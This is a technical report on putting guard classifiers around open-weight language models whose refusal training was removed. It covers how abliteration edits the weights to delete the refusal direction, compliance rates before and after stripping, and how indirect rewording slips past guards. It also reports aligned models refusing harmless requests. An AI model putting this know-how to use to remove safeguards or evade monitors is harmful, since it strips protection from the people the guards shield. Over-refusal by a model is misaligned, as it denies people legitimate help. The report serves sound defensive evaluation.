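# Guard classifiers around language models whose safety training has been removed

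## Stripped models, guard classifiers and why they are combined

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The large families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, come with safety training that makes the models refuse requests for help with weapons, malware or child abuse. A model that still has this training is called an aligned model. Hobbyists and companies also publish altered copies with the refusals removed, called safety-stripped models, or stripped models for short.

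A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. An operator who offers a stripped model as a service can use one guard to screen requests and another to screen answers. There is little direct evidence of how well these guards can replace the missing refusals. Researchers have mostly tested stripped models without guards, or guards around aligned models, so the performance of guards around stripped models mostly has to be inferred.

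### How refusal gets into a model

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned to do little except continue text. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, mostly instructions paired with good answers. If some of those answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. Eric Hartford's 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* describes how early open models learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Their makers trained them on its answers, which included refusals, and the models learned when to decline and in what words. In one dataset Hartford worked with, a user asks for help hiding "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, as a spy might, and the recorded answer declines to assist with espionage.

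Large developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add preference optimisation, which rewards the kind of answer raters prefer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some aligned by fine-tuning and some by preference optimisation. Before modification, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests.

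### Two ways to take it out

The same study gave rise to abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. As a model processes text, each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers, the activations. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. From many candidates, one per layer and position in the text, they kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change. Writing r̂ for that direction at unit length, they then changed every weight matrix W that writes to the activations:

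W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this edit no layer can write anything along r̂. The procedure needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. In the reverse experiment, adding the direction made Google's Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction separating refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones was nearly the same across small batches of prompts, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical). The direction separating refused *harmless* prompts from answered harmless ones was much less similar, at 0.39. The direction that abliteration removes therefore seems tied to harmful content in particular. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that the edit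 also affects a model's answers in ways other than making it comply.

An uncensored fine-tune produces a similar result through training. Hartford deleted the refusals, and the answers he considered biased, from an instruction dataset and then trained on the rest exactly as the original makers had. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this took about 26 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. His Dolphin models follow the same approach. Some producers combine fine-tuning with a weight edit. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned a Dolphin model made with both and reports a refusal rate of 2.2%.

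Abliteration has become by far the easier way to uncensor a model. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Producers released about 89 originals a month before November 2025, when Heretic, a tool that reduces abliteration to one typed command, first appeared in the data. Afterwards they released about 338 a month. 10a Labs defines uncensoring as the removal of refusals from a model's weights and excludes external filters from the definition. Guards are a candidate remedy because editing the weights does not affect a classifier that runs as a separate program.

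### What abliteration does to compliance

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from Alice, a company that sells AI security. In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026) tested five aligned models from five developers, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and a control, Dolphin 3.0 8B, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1. He abliterated all six with Heretic at its default settings and put 110 requests to each model before and after. There were 20 requests each on biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing and violent extremism, and 10 on child exploitation, all asked bluntly and without pretext. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the 1,320 answers into refused, partial and complied, and people audited its labels by hand. The standard for compliance varied by category. A malware answer had to contain functional code, and a phishing answer had to contain a web page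 ready to deploy. Orr counted partial answers as refusals.

| Model | Refused before, of 110 | Complied after, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 110 | 110 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 106 | 106 |
| Qwen3 8B | 105 | 109 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 99 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 106 |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B (control) | 47 | 107 |

Compliance among the five aligned models rose from 5.8% (32 of 550 answers) to 98.0% (539 of 550) after their safety training was removed. Partial answers counted as refusals, so the 98.0% is, if anything, too low, and the aligned models look safer than they were. How strongly a model refused beforehand made no visible difference. Nemotron, which had refused every request, answered all of them afterwards.

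Dolphin, the control, was designed to refuse nothing, but it refused 47 of these 110 requests until Orr abliterated it as well. Stripped models therefore vary in how much they still refuse, and an uncensored fine-tune may refuse more than its name suggests. Dolphin also makes Orr's results by category harder to interpret, because they pool all six models and Dolphin gave 63 of the 95 compliant answers before abliteration. After abliteration, the six models complied with 100% of phishing, chemical weapons and malware requests, 99.2% of biological weapons requests, 94.2% of violent extremism requests and 90.0% of child exploitation requests. Orr attributes the remaining refusals in the last two categories to misread prompts and sanitised answers, not to leftover safety training. He also noticed that many stripped models opened with a warning and then supplied what the user had asked for.

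Alice has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and Orr himself lists limits of the test. He used one tool, no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and no model above 30 billion parameters, and he cut answers off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. The most important limit is that he measured compliance, not whether the answers were accurate or usable, so a wrong recipe for a nerve agent counts the same as a right one.

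An independent check points the same way. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested 134 models on 627 requests that an attack planner might make. All 13 abliterated models failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). But the pass mark was strict, since one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of all the models failed. The change in a single model's score is better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, which Orr also tested, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after abliteration. This benchmark, too, measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

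### What a guard receives and returns

Meta's Llama Guard series is a typical example. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, describe a guard as a language model that need not share anything with the model it protects. The guard receives the user's request, with or without the answer, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, the guard also returns the numbers of the hazard categories it violates, out of 14. For English, Meta trained these guards on labelled answers written by Llama 2 and Llama 3.

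Behind the single word lies a probability. The guard assigns some likelihood to "unsafe", and an operator with access to that number can choose a threshold above which the service treats the text as harmful. Two quantities then describe the guard at that threshold:

- recall, the share of truly harmful items that it flags;
- the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake.

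Lowering a guard's threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

On Meta's internal English test set, Fedorov and colleagues found a false positive rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3-8B and 8.4% for a version compressed to 440 megabytes so that it runs on a phone. F1, a summary measure of accuracy that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), was 0.939 for the large guard and 0.904 for the small one. The small guard did worse in German, wrongly flagging 13.5% of harmless items. All these figures come from Meta's tests of its own product on its own data.

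When most traffic is harmless, even a false positive rate of 4% can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its input guard has a recall of 90%. The guard blocks 90 harmful requests and 396 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five blocked requests are harmful. This puts pressure on operators to raise the blocking threshold, which lets more harmful requests through.

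### The path of a request

With both guards in place, the layered setup, meaning the generator and every safety check around it, looks like this:

```
request → input classifier → generator → output classifier → user
```

The input classifier reads the request. If it flags the text, the service sends back a stock refusal and the generator, the model that writes the answers, never runs. Otherwise the generator writes an answer and the output classifier reads it, usually together with the request, before the service releases or withholds it. A leak is a harmful request that no guard stops and the generator answers. The share of harmful requests that leak is a product of three shares:

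leak rate = (missed by the input classifier) × (answered by the generator, of those missed) × (missed by the output classifier, of those answered)

Stripping a model directly raises the middle term, the chance that the model answers. On Orr's blunt requests it rose from about 0.06 to 0.98, which would multiply the leak rate by roughly 17 if the outer terms stayed the same. This estimate is inferred from a test without guards and could be off in either direction. Requests that get past an input classifier are probably vaguer than Orr's, and an aligned model may answer more of those anyway, in which case stripping would add less. The output classifier's term could also change, because the classifier would be receiving answers of a kind that an aligned model seldom writes.

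The arrangement works only if the operator controls the classifiers and gives users no access to the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the original developer has no oversight of a downloaded model.

### Why operators want both

Operators usually choose a stripped model with two guards over an aligned model because aligned models refuse requests needlessly. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) gives the example of a cautious model that answers a question about cutting off a fish's head with a warning about the fish's health. Hartford complained that aligned models balk at villains in fiction. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face gave CBS News a more serious example. When agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and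 refused to help, so the investigators turned to Chinese open-weight models. He did not describe those models as stripped, so his example shows the harm refusals can do but not whether abliteration would prevent it.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* offers a milder remedy for false refusals than stripping the model. It separates the direction behind them from the direction behind justified refusals and removes only the first, with adjustable strength. The low similarity between the two directions in *There Is More to Refusal* suggests that this separation is feasible. Guards also add false refusals, and two guards that each flag 4% of harmless traffic and err independently would together block almost 8% of it.

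Red-teaming, the practice of probing a system by imitating its attackers, is a stronger reason to use a stripped model, since the tester needs the harmful answer. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, names cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter says police may use altered models to simulate attacks. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company sells access to stripped models for such work. Abliteration.ai also offers a moderation layer that customers fill with their own rules. But 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that run on an uncensored model and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, and people who build a malware generator have no reason to install a guard.

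The idea of putting guards around a stripped model comes from the wish to set the rules oneself. Hartford argued for what he called composable alignment because different groups want different limits and, in his view, builders can only add their own to a model that arrives without any. He also wrote that resisting dangerous questions was plainly a good thing for a popular chatbot on the open web. The model card, or published description, in dphn's *dolphin 2.2 70b* warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests and tells deployers to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". Hartford and Fernandes repeat this advice in *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*. Neither card specifies what the layer should consist of, though a pair of guards fits the description. Dolphin models are behind 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, so the advice covers a good part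 of the field, but it is unknown how many deployers follow it.

The card of the model that Orr used as his control, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, does not include the advice. It leaves the owner of the system to set the guidelines in the system prompt. That is a weaker kind of layer, because the generator has to follow it. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect of system prompts on abliterated models. With its default system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests, against 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. They traced only part of the difference between the models to the wording of the prompts and suspected that model families respond differently to system-level instructions.

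## What the input classifier must catch once the model stops refusing

The leak rate is easiest to work out one request at a time. For a harmful request x, the chance of a leak is

leak(x) = m_in(x) × a(x) × m_out(x)

The factors are the three shares from the earlier formula, now treated as probabilities for a single request, each conditional on the previous step. The input classifier misses the request with probability m_in(x), the generator answers it with probability a(x), and the output classifier misses the answer with probability m_out(x). The leak rate of the layered setup is the average of leak(x) over all the harmful requests it receives.

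The leak rate before any output screening cannot be reliably estimated by multiplying a guard's average miss rate by a generator's average compliance rate, each from its own test, because the generator may be more or less likely to answer the requests that the guard misses. For example, if a guard misses half of all harmful requests and a generator answers half of them, multiplying gives a leak rate of 25%. The true rate is 50% if the generator answers exactly the requests that the guard misses, and zero if it answers exactly the others.

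Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that receive the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the layers fail, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the right combined rate only when ρ is zero. When ρ is positive, the second layer still stops some of what the first lets through, but more gets past both than multiplication predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an open-weight model surrounded by seven safeguards, and the combined miss rates they estimated from single-layer rates were too low in every comparison with enough data to tell.

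An aligned generator is a second layer of defense because its refusals stop requests that the guard missed. How much protection it adds depends on how often the guard misses the same requests that the generator answers.

### Guards miss the requests that an aligned model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap on aligned models. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in three wordings. The aim is only implied in the indirect wording, stated plainly in the direct one, and stated outright in the blunt one. Two people checked 100 of these sets and judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them. They usually agreed on which version was indirect but often swapped the direct and blunt ones, so the contrast between indirect wording and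 the other two is more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

The generator was Google's Gemma 4 31B with its safety training intact. Karne sampled eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It answered 344 requests in a softer wording after refusing the blunt version all eight times, and Karne calls these requests flipped.

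Karne graded the answers against the original request, because a softly worded request might simply be a milder one that a model may be right to answer. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 flipped requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of the answers harmful.

Karne then ran four guards on the same texts: Llama Guard 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, which reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and used that threshold for all three wordings. In the table, "refused" and "answered" describe what Gemma did with the request.

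| Guard | Recall, indirect: refused | Recall, indirect: answered | Recall, blunt: refused | Recall, blunt: answered | Flipped requests passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 95% | 50% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 99% | 75% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 100% | 75% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 77% | 42% | 153 |

Every guard caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, in every wording. For indirect requests, the ratio of the two catch rates ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. The catch rates for answered blunt requests are based on only 12 cases, so 50% means six requests.

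The same pattern could appear if Gemma answered the milder categories of harm and the guards flagged the more severe ones. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories, and in each one the four guards taken together still caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. In a few small categories, a few individual guards caught answered requests more often.

Allowing more false positives helps some guards much more than others. When Karne let each guard wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless messages, WildGuard passed only 39 of the 344 flipped requests, but Llama Guard 3 still passed 272.

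Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) provide a partial check on these results in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested Llama Guard 3 and 15 aligned models from four developers on existing requests that had been reworded to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. For each model, they set the guard to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Llama Guard 3 then caught about 40% of all the harmful prompts but only 19% of the ones the model had answered. A guard score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds that the model refused, even after they controlled for whether the prompt was harmful and how many of the other models refused it.

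The weak point of this check is that Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. When they audited 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unusual words. The 19% is therefore weak evidence about real compliance. Karne's labels are better evidence because a model judged each answer and human annotators checked the labels, though the annotators called some answers compliant that the model had called evasive.

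Multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the model's answer rate can badly underestimate leaks, as Karne's figures show. Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of the blunt requests and Gemma answered 1.9% of them. The product of these rates predicts less than one leak in 647 requests, but there were six. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, a correlation of only about 0.25 accounts for the difference, because when both rates are low, their product is much smaller than the correlation term.

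### Blunt wording as a shared signal of harm

The guard and the generator are separate models, and the guard has no access to the generator's decision. If they fail on the same requests, the reason has to lie in the text of those requests. Karne's explanation is that both models treat a request as more likely to be harmful the more openly it states its aim.

To test this on the generator, Karne built a direction for harmfulness in Gemma's activations, using the same kind of subtraction that abliteration uses to find the refusal direction. Karne then measured how far each request lay along it, in units of the standard deviation among harmless messages. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 units when worded indirectly and 4.9 when worded bluntly. Those it answered stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 in all three wordings. On average, the 344 flipped requests lay 3.8 units lower in the version that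 Gemma answered than in the blunt version, although they asked for the same thing.

Karne found the same drop inside Qwen3Guard, where the flipped requests lost 2.1 units. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on this guard. Karne computed the average change in its activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. The guard had been flagging 26% of these requests. It flagged 91% with half of the average change added and 100% with all of it. A random change of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%.

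Blunt wording seems to account for much of the effect, even without harmful content. Karne computed the change from harmless requests reworded in the same way, and adding all of it raised the flag rate to 96%. With the harmfulness direction removed from the original change, the rate still reached 85%. Karne cautions that the experiment tested one guard and one kind of intervention, and that information about harm may sit elsewhere in the activations. But the result fits the flag rates of all four guards, and it explains why monitors that read Gemma's activations showed the same gap and why retraining a guard on all three wordings closed most of it.

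Once a model's safety training is removed and it answers everything, only the guard's sensitivity to wording still affects whether a harmful request gets an answer. That sensitivity is unchanged because nobody has edited the guard.

### The same guards in front of a generator that answers everything

Karne did not test a model with its safety training removed, but the published tables contain enough data for an estimate. A guard that reads only the request gives it the same score whichever model answers it. When Karne replaced Gemma with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the guards' scores stayed the same and only the record of which requests the model had answered changed. Qwen answered 482 of the indirect requests, more than Gemma did, and even the best guard let through 195 of Qwen's 470 flipped requests.

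The estimate makes two assumptions. The setup has an input classifier and no output classifier, so m_out is 1, and the stripped generator answers every request it receives, so a is 1. The number of leaks for the aligned model is then the number of requests it answers times the guard's miss rate on those. For the stripped model it is all 647 requests times the guard's overall miss rate. With Llama Guard 3 and indirect wording:

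- aligned: 340 × 0.96 ≈ 326 leaks
- stripped: 647 × 0.85 ≈ 550 leaks

With blunt wording, the same guard's leaks rise from 12 × 0.50 = 6 to 647 × 0.06 ≈ 39. The table lists the leaks for all four guards, with the aligned model's count before the arrow and the stripped model's count after it.

| Guard | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 340 → 647 | 71 → 647 | 12 → 647 |
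| Llama Guard 3 | 326 → 550 | 46 → 149 | 6 → 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 252 → 388 | 22 → 71 | 3 → 6 |
| WildGuard | 180 → 298 | 19 → 78 | 3 → 6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 → 265 | 43 → 168 | 7 → 155 |

These figures are estimates calculated from measurements. Karne reports rates to two decimals, so a count for a stripped model can be off by about three in either direction, which matters for the values of 6 in the last column.

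For indirect requests, removing Gemma's safety training multiplies leaks by only about 1.5 to 1.7, because Gemma was already answering more than half of these requests. For blunt requests, the outcome depends almost entirely on the guard. With Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, very few get through even when the generator refuses nothing. With gpt-oss-safeguard, leaks rise from about 7 to about 155, because the guard missed roughly a quarter of the blunt requests and Gemma had been refusing nearly all of them. While Gemma still refused, those misses caused almost no leaks, so nobody would have noticed them from the leak count.

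Some of the 155 may come from how Karne set the threshold. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decides some verdicts. Between repeated runs, 17% to 25% of the verdicts changed. Karne took a majority vote over three runs but still reports 153 leaks from this guard among the flipped requests in one count and 162 in another. An operator who can accept more false positives may get better results from this guard on blunt requests.

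Llama Guard 3 stops 6 blunt requests that Gemma would have answered and about 608 that the stripped generator would have answered, judging by the unguarded row. Stripping raises compliance with blunt requests 54-fold, from 12 to 647, but raises leaks through Llama Guard 3 only about sixfold, because the guard catches most of the newly answered requests. The formula for two layers gives the same result. If the generator never refuses, p₂ is 1 and the term under the root is zero, so correlation between the layers has no effect and the chance that both fail is p₁, the guard's miss rate.

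On the 647 requests in the table, a good input classifier brings a stripped model back to roughly the level of an aligned model without a guard. The aligned Gemma with no guard leaks 340 indirect, 71 direct and 12 blunt requests, and the stripped generator behind WildGuard leaks about 298, 78 and 6. An aligned model behind WildGuard leaks fewer still, at 180, 19 and 3. Llama Guard 3 does not bring the stripped model back to the level of the unguarded aligned model in any of the three wordings, and gpt-oss-safeguard does so only for indirect requests.

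This comparison somewhat understates the difference between the two models. Karne counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once in eight attempts, so the counts overstate how often Gemma would answer a user who asked only once. Under the assumption made here, the stripped model would comply every time.

Assuming full compliance is a simplification, but it introduces little error for a thoroughly abliterated model. Orr measured 98.0% compliance on blunt requests. If a stripped model refused 2% of Karne's requests, and the guard had missed all of those, there would be at most 13 fewer leaks. The correction could be much larger for an uncensored fine-tune such as Dolphin, which still refused many of Orr's requests. It is also unclear how useful the additional answers would be. Karne graded answers that Gemma gave, and a stripped model might give less competent answers to the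 requests that Gemma refused in every wording.

Some evidence suggests that when a guard misses harmful requests, the amount of harm depends on how often the model refuses them itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text to models that accept images. None of these models had had its safety training removed. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which read only text, blocked none of the requests. Behind either guard, Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful answers to only 4%, because it refuses most such requests itself. Pixtral 12B, which refuses far fewer, gave harmful answers to 59% behind one guard and 61% behind the other, against 60% with no guard.

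### Adding another input classifier

If one guard lets too much through, an operator can add another and block any request that either one flags. Karne tried this with every pair of seven monitors (the four guards and three that read Gemma's activations) and counted how many of the 344 flipped requests got past both.

The best pair was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard. With each guard set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the pair leaked 108 requests, against 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the two guards flag different harmless messages, so together they flagged 1.8% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaks only 116 when allowed to flag 1.8%. Karne then adjusted both thresholds so that the pair flagged 1% in total, and it leaked 163, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. None of the 21 pairs beat the best single guard at that 1% limit. Averaging two guards' scores, instead of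 blocking a request when either guard flags it, did better for one pair, which leaked 133. All seven guards together leaked 184.

Karne attributes this to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict. But the excess was mostly small. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, for example, jointly missed 203 flipped requests, compared with the 180 expected if their failures were unrelated. Karne calculates that even with unrelated misses, the best pair would have had 149 leaks, barely fewer than the 153 of gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The false positive budget therefore seems to be the main reason pairing helped so little. Two guards that share a 1% budget must each run at a stricter threshold, so each misses more.

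These counts also cover only the flipped requests, those with at least one wording mild enough for Gemma to answer. A generator without safety training answers the rest too, and Karne does not report how pairs do on them. The guards catch these other requests more readily, so a pair might do better over the whole set, but this has not been tested.

Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that the kind of classifier matters more than the number. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command. The test used 560 harmful actions, all ordinary written cases with no attacker adapting to the checks. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A layer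 of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one judge, it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang could not establish why the judges fail together. Some actions are hard for any judge, which accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on the method of calculation. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from a field they did not cover. Text-matching rules also suit commands better than conversation, where a request can avoid every listed word. If an operator added rules as a different kind of check in front of a stripped chat model, the rules would probably catch the blunt requests, which the better guards already catch, and miss the indirect ones.

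### Which recall figure applies, and to what traffic

Karne argues that developers should judge a guard by its recall on the requests that the model would answer, since catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. For an aligned model this is right. But the two recall figures are connected:

overall recall = (share answered) × (recall on answered) + (share refused) × (recall on refused)

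As the share of harmful requests the model answers approaches 1, the classifier's recall on answered requests approaches its recall on all harmful requests. Benchmarks ordinarily report recall on all harmful requests, so that figure is the right one for a model that answers everything.

Llama Guard 3 looks better after the model loses its refusals, even though the number of leaks rises. It caught 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, and it would catch 15% of those answered by a model stripped of its refusals. On blunt requests, the figure would rise from 50% to 94%. An evaluator who compared the two setups only by recall on answered requests would wrongly conclude that the one without refusals was safer.

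The benchmark also has to contain requests like those the service receives. Of Karne's 647 original requests, 633 were direct or blunt. If Llama Guard 3's flag rates for each wording apply to the originals, its recall on them would be about 84%, even though its recall on indirect requests is only 15%. Mishra and colleagues found a similar contrast. On held-out prompts of the familiar kind, Llama Guard 3 scored nearly every harmful prompt above every harmless one. On their reworded prompts, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one only 81% of the time.

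Published results for guarded aligned models need a further adjustment because they usually add the guard's blocks to the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted them separately. When they sent 100 harmful requests in a disguised text form through WildGuard to two open-weight models, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. If the models had refused nothing, up to 72 of every 100 requests could have been answered, far more than a reader would expect from treating the combined figure as the guard's own.

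None of these tests uses traffic from an actual uncensored service, where the mix of requests may well differ. Given the share of malicious applications that 10a Labs found, harmful requests may be much more common there than on a general chatbot. Their wording is harder to predict. Users who expect no refusal have little reason to disguise what they want, which would make their requests easier for the guards to catch. But a user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, and since a stripped model won't refuse, only the input classifier can stop the request before the output stage.

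The mix of indirect and blunt requests can decide which guard is better. Suppose a service's harmful requests are all of these two kinds, and each guard catches and misses them at the rates Karne reports. In front of the aligned Gemma, gpt-oss-safeguard leaks less than WildGuard once about one request in eight is indirect. In front of a generator that answers everything, it leaks less only if about four in five are. The one-in-eight figure is rough because it depends on a handful of blunt requests that Gemma answered, but it is far below four in five. An operator who picked a guard because it worked well around an aligned model could easily have picked the wrong one for a stripped model.

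The number of leaks also depends on the harmless traffic used to set the threshold. Karne repeated the calibration with harmless messages from another collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The old thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of these messages, and restoring the 1% rate raised WildGuard's leaks among the flipped requests from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. People use uncensored models for violent fiction and security work, among other things, and much of that text is harmless but resembles harmful text. An operator who insisted on flagging only 1% of that harmless text would probably have to raise the thresholds again, and more harmful requests would get through than estimated here for a stripped model.

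## How the answers of a stripped model differ

An output classifier reads what the generator writes, so its input changes when someone strips the generator, even though the classifier stays the same. Three things change:

- a larger share of the answers is harmful;
- refusals and safe redirections, such as a helpline number in place of instructions, almost disappear;
- the harmful answers may differ in wording and quality from those in the guard's training data.

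### Why the changes need different repairs

If a larger share of the answers is harmful, the guard gets the same kinds of text in different proportions, which is a base-rate shift. A change in the wording or quality of the harmful answers is a text shift. The probability of an answer with text t and label y (harmful or harmless) is P(y) × P(t | y), where a base-rate shift changes P(y) and a text shift changes P(t | y).

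Suppose 10,000 requests get past the input classifier and 100 of them are harmful. At the compliance rates that Orr measured, an aligned generator answers about 6 of the 100 and a stripped one answers 98. Suppose also that the output classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. If harmful answers from the two generators look alike, both rates stay the same, but the classifier misses about 10 harmful answers from the stripped generator and fewer than one from the aligned one. The prior odds that an answer is harmful are 6 to 9,994 with the aligned generator and 98 to 9,902 with the stripped one, which is about 16 times higher. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at any given classifier score rise by the same factor, so an answer whose score used to indicate a 5% chance of harm now has about a 46% chance. The operator can correct for this by lowering the threshold,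 without retraining the classifier.

Now suppose that 30 of the 98 harmful answers open with a warning, that the guard's training data contained few such answers, and that the guard catches only 40% of them. Recall falls from 90% to about 75%, and the guard misses about 25 harmful answers instead of 10. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy if these answers score about as low as harmless answers that also contain warnings, such as medical advice, because the guard would then block the medical advice too. The guard needs labelled examples of harmful answers that open with a warning.

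The loss of refusals shifts the text of the safe answers. In the example, the aligned model refused 94 harmful requests and the stripped model refused 2. The stripped model's other safe answers to harmful requests, such as sanitised replies or answers that misread the question, are harder to recognise as safe. A false positive rate measured mostly on refusals is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a stripped model, and the operator has to measure it again on the kind of answers that model gives.

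### How often stripped models answer

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safety training. They removed it using abliteration, which they call refusal ablation, and fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They asked the models 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, to judge whether the models complied. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The table gives compliance on the biological questions and the quality ratings, both in percent.

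| Model | Complied: original | Complied: abliterated | Complied: fine-tuned | Quality: original | Quality: abliterated | Quality: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 67 | 58 | 80 | 81 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 99 | 78 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | – | 80 | 97 | – | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75 | 92 | 79 | 87 | 82 | 69 |
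| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 93 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 89 |

Every abliterated model with at least 7 billion parameters complied with 98% to 100% of the questions in all three fields, so the size of the base-rate shift depends mostly on how often the original model complied. The shift is close to the maximum for Llama 3.1 8B, which had refused every biology question, and small for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had already complied with three quarters of them.

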